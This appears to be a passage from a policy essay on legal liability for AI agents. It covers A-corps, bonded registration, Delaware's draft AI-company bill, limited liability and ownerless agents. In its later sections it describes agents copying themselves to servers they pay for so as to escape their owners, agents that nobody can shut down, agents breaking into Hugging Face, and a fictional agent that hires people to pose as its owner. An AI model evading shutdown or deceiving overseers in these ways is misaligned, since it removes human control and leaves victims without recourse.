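Assume that a court holds the camera group liable for the full $1 million. The group still has its $50,000 and has no insurance.

| Legal form | Group pays | Members can owe | Certain to go unpaid | Who receives court papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered partnership | $50,000 | $950,000 | $0 | Any partner the victim can find |
| Registered cooperative | $50,000 | $0 | $950,000 | Registered office |
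| Cooperative whose rules require another $100 each | $50,000 | $50,000 | $900,000 | Registered office |
| Limited company | $50,000 | $0 | $950,000 | Registered office or agent |
| Wyoming DAO LLC | $50,000 | $0 | $950,000 | Agent in Wyoming |

If the partners shared the remaining $950,000 equally, each would pay $1,900. But the site's owner doesn't have to collect it equally. If the owner can find only ten partners with money, those ten could owe $95,000 each and would then have to pursue the other 490, many of whom they know only by a pseudonym. The amount a partner pays can therefore depend more on how easy they are to find than on whether they were at fault.

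The limited-liability forms protect the members, but the site's owner recovers about 5% of the loss. The owner could recover less, because ordinary company law would not stop the group from spending $30,000 of its money on model fees before the accident.

The table leaves out personal fault. Limited liability protects people from the group's debts, but not from claims over their own carelessness. Whichever form the group chose, the site's owner could sue the member who wrote the instructions, but would have to prove negligence, and that member may not have $950,000 either.

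In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a compromise in which shareholders would pay for a company's wrongs in proportion to their holdings. Each camera trader would owe $1,900 and no more. This is fairer than either extreme, but collecting $1,900 from each of 500 people could use up much of the money. Insurance would be simpler. If the chance of such an accident were 0.5% a year, the fair premium for $1 million of cover would be $5,000 a year, or $10 a member.

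### The A-corp

In these legal forms, people own the group and people normally run it, even if an agent does most of the work. AI managers would instead run the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose. A public record would name its human owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was recorded, as with land.

Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, issued by the government in the version described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). An agent holding the key could sign contracts and spend money for the A-corp, and could give other agents narrower powers through signed tokens, much like those South and colleagues designed. Banks and shops would check the tokens against a public registry. The A-corp could not argue that one of these agents had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat everything done with the A-corp's credentials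 as the A-corp's own act.

This would connect an agent's actions to a person. Arbel and colleagues also expect it to produce thick identity, a lasting unit that the law can penalise. Their argument has four premises:

1. An agent needs resources to achieve any goal, and without computing power it cannot run at all.
2. Agents would hold these resources through A-corps.
3. A court can take an A-corp's assets when it harms someone.
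4. Capable agents act to protect the resources on which their goals depend.

The agents in charge would therefore take precautions against harming people, and would share control only with agents whose goals match their own. A-corps whose agents misjudged whom to trust would eventually run out of money and close, leaving those that had organised themselves well.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second doesn't fit small owners well. A hobbyist pays for the agent's model by card and may run the software on a home computer. If a court emptied the A-corp's account, the hobbyist could pay for another month. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that an owner who dislikes the agents' plans for the money can take it out as dividends.

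The third premise holds only up to the value of an A-corp's assets, so an A-corp with little money could be judgment-proof. The evidence for the fourth premise is indirect and comes mainly from simulations. Closing badly run A-corps would weed them out over time, but only after they had done damage, and their victims would bear any losses the assets didn't cover.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough owners to register voluntarily. A bank can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a stranger whom the agent defames can't. Some businesses would also rather not know whose agent they are dealing with. They therefore argue that the law should eventually require agents that act in public to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Arbel and colleagues also suggest a milder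 version limited to areas such as finance and healthcare.

### Registration with a bond

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes registering the agent at one of three levels:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records defined facts about it, and its owner gets legal protections in return, including limited liability.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond and an agreed way to settle disputes.

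A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay up to a fixed sum if the person responsible does not. In Werbach's scheme, the agent's owner would post the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can release money when set conditions are met. Arbel and colleagues advise against blockchains for A-corps because many of these systems grew out of a wish to stay anonymous and avoid the state. For a victim, the technology matters less than whether the bond is large enough and who decides when it pays out.

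The levels would suit small owners better than a single demanding standard. Someone whose agent sorts photographs could use only the identifier, while the camera group might need a bond because its agent spends money and contacts other businesses. If a surety charged 2% a year, a $100,000 bond would cost the group $2,000 a year, or $4 a member. The bond and the group's $50,000 would together cover 15% of the loss in the example.

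Werbach hopes that registration would give insurers the information they need to price coverage for agents, and that its benefits would attract owners without a legal mandate. This could work for businesses that want customers to trust them, but it would do little about owners who prefer to stay anonymous, like the owner of MJ Rathbun.

### Delaware's draft bill

More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are registered in Delaware, so its company law matters beyond the state. In June 2026 a state committee proposed a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage. As Quinn reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), the proposal was still a draft on 19 November, and no legislator had introduced it.

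Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, argued for the AIC in Fortune (2026), writing that it would create "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and that Nay founded the firm building it. In October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

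The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would have the state first test AICs in a supervised programme, for up to two years each. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. Only organisations could apply, so a hobbyist would need to set up a company first. The 500 camera traders would also have to form a Delaware company, which would then own the AIC.

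The AIC must have a registered agent with a staffed office in Delaware to receive court papers. The agent must hold contact details for a human representative if the member has named one. If a claimant can't reach the agent, the Secretary of State accepts the papers instead. The public record names the member, but if the member is a company, the record may not reveal the people behind it.

An AIC may test its business only with other organisations, not with private individuals. Before dealing with them, it must disclose who owns it, its registration number, how to complain, and that its owner has a liability shield. These disclosures protect customers and suppliers, but someone in Scott Shambaugh's position, who never did business with the agent's owner, would receive none of them.

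The member does not have to pay an AIC's debts merely because it owns the AIC. It loses this protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or allows business that it should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The draft's definition of "wilful" includes conduct that the member should have known was illegal. The draft also presumes that an AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts, much as Ayres and Balkin recommend.

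Protection against claims that the AIC was merely the member's instrument also depends on the AIC being adequately capitalised. Its assets must exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash. The member must add money whenever needed to meet these requirements, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty.

Read literally, that duty could cancel the member's limited liability. Suppose the minimum is $25,000 and an AIC with $50,000 and no debts becomes liable for $1 million. To be adequately capitalised again, it would need assets of more than $1,025,000, so its member would have to add about $975,000. Another clause protects the member from having to pay the AIC's debts, even "indirectly", and the draft does not explain how the two clauses interact. If the member is a company with no other assets, the victim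 may get little whichever clause prevails. Applicants must show at the start that they have enough capital themselves, but the continuing duty concerns the AIC's capital.

The draft is better at stopping agents. Applicants must swear that they can shut down their agents, and the official in charge can suspend an AIC immediately if there are reasonable grounds to believe it has broken the law or harmed residents. The member can appeal to a committee but can't appeal the committee's decision to a court, which gives an honest business too little protection against a mistake.

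The AI manager must record every action it takes, and the member must keep the records for at least two years after the test. Outsiders could not use Delaware's freedom of information law to see what the state collects. A victim who sued could presumably still ask the court to order the AIC to hand over its own copies.

Spotlight Delaware reports that supporters want to see how such companies behave and use the results to write permanent rules. But a test with approved applicants and willing business partners would reveal little about the owners who cause the most trouble, since few of them would apply. An AIC would at least always have an owner. By contrast, Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed letting AI agents own corporations themselves.

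### Limited liability as a shield

An owner can also use a company to become judgment-proof on purpose. Someone with $200,000 in savings could put an agent in a company with $1,000 in its account. If the agent then caused $100,000 of harm and a court could not find the owner careless, the victim would recover $1,000. An owner with ten agents could put each in a separate company, so that a claim against one company could not be paid from the money in the others.

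William Carlton, a New York taxi owner, did something very similar. He held shares in ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. After one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, New York's highest court refused in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) to hold Carlton personally liable merely because the company that owned the cab had too little money. The majority thought the legislature should raise the insurance minimum if it was too low.

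Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability by arguing that careless owners would still be liable for their own conduct, and that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would not make them more careful. They also argue that registering and funding each company costs enough to discourage people from creating thousands of them. If experience proves them wrong, they would accept broader liability for owners.

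The point about care is right, but limited liability, like a lack of savings, gives people less reason to decide against running a dangerous agent. It would also undermine any strict liability for keepers. If the company counts as the keeper, the person who controls it could avoid the rule for the price of registering the company. Germany lets companies be the keepers of cars, but compulsory insurance protects the people those cars injure.

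Courts can disregard a company and make its owners pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They may do so when owners commit fraud, mix the company's money with their own or leave it with far too little capital, though *Walkovszky* shows that too little capital alone may not be enough. A 1991 study by the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of roughly 1,600 American decisions. They did so less often in tort cases (31%) than in contract cases (42%), although accident victims, unlike people who sign a contract, cannot check the company's finances first. These percentages cover only disputes that reached a reported decision, and few victims of a small agent could afford to take a dispute that far.

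A minimum capital requirement takes effect before anyone is hurt, but the amount can be far too small for a serious accident, and the requirement keeps out people with little money. The owner cannot spend a bond, and the company that issues it has a reason to ask what the agent can do. Insurance usually provides the most cover for each dollar, if the policy doesn't exclude AI.

A sensible law would limit members' liability only while their group had insurance or a bond in proportion to what its agent could do. The people who configured the agent would still be liable for their own carelessness. If the group let its cover lapse, each member would owe a proportionate share of the loss. Legislators would have to set the amount of cover when they created this legal form, since New York's judges would not correct a low minimum. Delaware's draft leaves its minimum capital entirely to the Secretary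 of State.

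## Agents whose owner is unknown or does not exist

A claimant may recover little from a company with $1,000 in its account, but can at least find the company. Some agents have no company or known person behind them. The owner may be hiding, may have died or forgotten the agent, or may have deliberately given up control of it. People can also set up an agent that nobody controls from the start.

### From hidden owners to no owner

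Some agents have hidden owners. MJ Rathbun's owner, for example, is still anonymous. Such an agent still has a keeper, but that person is hard to find.

An ordinary agent usually stops running soon after its owner dies, because the model provider and the host cut off service once the owner's bank card stops working. An agent that earns enough to cover its own costs could continue. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, gives the example of an automated newsletter that gathers articles, emails them to subscribers, collects payment and pays its own bills. If the record of its owner were lost, the newsletter would still go out. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, add that an owner can lose the only key to an agent, or belong to a DAO whose members gradually stop taking part. Their paper is design fiction, and nobody appears to have documented a case of a dead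 person's agent harming a stranger.

The best-documented example of people giving up control is Tornado Cash, an ordinary program rather than an AI agent, which makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. In 2020 its developers permanently removed their own ability to change its main parts.

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, involves AI agents that hold their own cryptocurrency, issue tokens to raise money and start new agents. Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) that even the people who launched these agents cannot shut them down. Truth Terminal, a better-known agent created by the researcher Andy Ayrey, obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. It was less independent than Spore.fun's agents because it depended on an X account, which the company could have suspended.

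Nobody has documented an agent escaping its owner by copying itself to a server it pays for, though no technical barrier remains, according to Lopez (2026) in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not escape in this way, because they kept running on OpenAI's own computers (*on the loose*, in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional). *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls agents that pay for and extend their own operation a "near-term possibility". People may release such agents deliberately before any escape. Hyperdimensional's writer has met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to do so.

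### How accountability thins out

Hu and Rong ask who can step in decisively when an agent has to be stopped. The host can stop an agent on a rented server, but the answer is less clear on decentralized infrastructure, where many people's computers work together under shared rules and no company is in charge. They use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how far the systems beneath an agent resist being stopped by any one party. Hardness doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence, so a simple program on a large blockchain may have much more of it than a brilliant agent on a commercial server.

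They then look for someone accountable at each level of such a system. The owner of an undersea cable carries data without knowing what it is, and an internet company passes on messages it cannot read. A blockchain's maintainers process every transaction that follows its rules. Someone who lends a computer to the network may be unable to see what it is running. Each has a fair reason not to be held accountable for what others do with the service, and nobody can sue the agent. This is Thompson's problem of many hands again, except that these people never joined an organisation together.

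The argument is more convincing about stopping an agent than about paying for the harm, because even if no single participant can end the agent, somebody still chose to launch it there. Hu and Rong also note that an agent needs people to buy its tokens and sell it computing time, so several parties acting together may be able to stop it even if none could alone. In 2016, after a thief took roughly $50 million of cryptocurrency from an investment fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum network adopted a change that reversed the theft. The minority who refused continued with a separate version of the blockchain. A network will not make such a change for a victim who has lost a few thousand dollars.

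### Suing the ship

Maritime law has long dealt with dangerous property whose owners are far away. In an action *in rem* (Latin for "against a thing"), the claimant sues the ship. Suppose a freighter damages a pier, and its owner is a shell company in a country that ignores foreign judgments. The pier's owner applies for a warrant from a court that covers the port where the ship is docked, and an officer arrests the ship so that it cannot sail. The shipowner usually then comes forward and posts security to get it back. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship and pay claimants from the proceeds.

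American courts can hold a ship liable even when its owner is not. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court did so after a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law required the ship to take on.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an ownerless agent could have a duty to pay for damage without having a vote or being conscious. A court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software. Some agents would also have to register before doing business, and a court could revoke their registration. Model providers would check the register and refuse to serve an agent whose registration had been revoked.

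### What a court could take from an agent

Suppose Fagan's newsletter reprints a photographer's pictures without permission and a court values her claim at $30,000. The newsletter has $12,000, and its owner is unknown.

If a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange holds the money, the court can order that company to hand it over. If only the agent holds the key to the money, no company can hand it over. The issuers of some tokens tied to the dollar can freeze them, which stops the agent from spending them but does not by itself pay the photographer. There is precedent for suing the money itself. In *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts* (2020), the American government brought an *in rem* case against funds it had traced to North Korean hackers. Agents can also hold large sums. *The algorithmic principal* describes Luna, an AI entity that manages treasuries worth millions of dollars.

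Accounts are harder to turn into cash. The newsletter's name, web address and subscriber list might be worth $15,000 to a buyer, because copying the software would not provide them. If the court could transfer them, the photographer would receive $27,000 in all. An email account has no resale value, and closing it would only hinder the agent. Prepaid computing time might be worth a few hundred dollars, but cancelling it could stop the agent.

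The comparison with ships is imperfect because a ship cannot copy itself. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a sanctioned agent could start a copy with new credentials, much as a dishonest trader closes an indebted company and opens another. They suggest recording which agent created which and requiring a deposit for each identity, but these measures work only for agents that register.

Arrest also brings out a hidden owner only if the property is worth more than the claim. The owner of a $20 million ship will come to court to answer a claim for $1 million. The newsletter's owner would be foolish to do so, since they would save $12,000 but face a claim for $30,000.

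Fagan suggests that when nobody can trace an agent's owner, the law should often give the agent to whoever first gains access and takes charge. The government or a charity could add a bounty if the agent would not otherwise be worth taking. The new owner would then pay tax and answer for later harm. But a bounty might tempt people to break into agents that do have owners, so a court should first declare the agent ownerless. It should also pay the photographer before the new owner gets anything.

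### Code that nobody can own

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen cryptocurrency. The sanctions prohibited Americans from dealing with its "property", which the Treasury took to include the code. Six users sued. One had used the program to donate to Ukraine's war effort without attracting Russian hackers.

In *Van Loon v. Treasury* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the users. The law let the government block property in which a foreign person had an interest, and the court held that property must be something a person can own. At least twenty of the program's parts did not qualify because, after the 2020 change, nobody could alter or remove them or exclude anyone from using them. The lower court had compared the code to a vending machine, but the appeals court replied that a vending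 machine has an owner who can unplug it. It also noted that the hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling is narrow. It interprets sanctions statutes, binds federal courts in only three states, and does not cover code that someone can still change or disconnect. It therefore would not cover a typical OpenClaw agent, whose files are on a machine where someone can delete them. The decision matters most for an agent whose code is beyond anyone's control. A court could still target money the agent keeps at an exchange, but an order against the code would be pointless even if the law allowed it.

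Giving up control did not protect the developers from prosecution. A Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges, both more serious.

### Would personhood let people escape?

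Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, opposes making AI systems legal persons. Companies are persons in law, but they consist of people to whom a court can trace decisions. An AI system is something people made, and Chesterman fears its makers would "hide behind synthetic fronts". If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that an AI person might have only the assets its creators gave it. The creators would then determine how much their victims could recover.

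*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) warns that such a shield would also remove the incentive to make AI safe. Compulsory insurance or human oversight could prevent this but would require substantial changes to existing law.

Defenders of personhood reply that it can add to human accountability instead of replacing it. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) accepts that the criticism applies to badly designed schemes, and would give legal agency to the company that operates the system so that its decisions are easier to see and govern. Leibo and colleagues focus mainly on agents whose owners are dead or impossible to identify. In those cases, a claim against the agent does not help anyone escape liability, because there was no one else to sue.

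That is true once an agent has no owner, but the rule could also encourage people to create such agents. If the photographer could recover only what the newsletter held, anyone with a risky plan would have a reason to put $12,000 into an agent and disappear. The law would have to state that suing an agent never releases the person who launched it. Personhood would then add little, because courts can already seize money without calling it a person. Chesterman's alternatives are more useful to a victim: traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and money set aside in advance to pay for harm.

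### Making the launcher pay

Fagan imagines a company whose AI, told only to "generate profit", sets up a business of its own. He argues that strict liability could make the company pay even if it could not have foreseen or prevented this. He also thinks the company should own the new business, much as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The company would then have both the profits and the liabilities.

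The case for liability is stronger against someone who gives up control on purpose. Arbel and colleagues point out that owners cannot prevent every harm, but that does not help a launcher who deliberately gave up the ability to shut the agent down. *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that people who bear full liability will control their agents tightly and limit what the agents can achieve, but tight control is an advantage for strangers whom the agents might harm.

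Such a rule needs limits. A volunteer who publishes agent software has not launched the agents other people run on it, and someone who sells an agent should be free of later claims once an identified buyer takes over. A launcher's death is harder to handle because the heirs may have divided the estate years before the agent causes harm, but a deposit would help. If the newsletter's launcher had been required to leave $20,000 with a court or an insurer, that sum and the newsletter's own $12,000 would cover the photographer's whole claim.

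### Forbidding launches without a responsible person

A stricter law would ban launching an agent unless a named person or company had agreed to answer for it. Leibo and colleagues consider this insufficient, because sponsors die or hide and may argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. Strict liability would remove that defense. To deal with sponsors' deaths, the law could require a named successor and make an agent's permission to do business expire unless someone renewed it each year. Hidden sponsors would remain a problem wherever services did not check.

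Hu and Fangting invent a technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir, and explore how people could evade it. In their scenario, criminals fake an owner's death to steal the agents. Later, an agent hires people to pose as its owner, so its paperwork is in order even though nobody can arrange to meet the owner. Hu and Fangting developed the scenario in dialogue with language models, which is a good way to find loopholes but doesn't show how often people would use them.

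The newsletter Hyperdimensional opposes a complete ban on ownerless agents, comparing it to the War on Drugs. It argues that if no ownerless agent can work legally, even harmless ones have a reason to turn to crime. It proposes instead to give each agent a lasting identifier and freeze the assets of those that break the law. The objection is reasonable against a ban on all business with existing ownerless agents, but much weaker against a ban on launching new ones, because that ban applies to people. Those who talk openly of releasing such agents can be identified and located today, and a court could order them not to while they are still able to comply.
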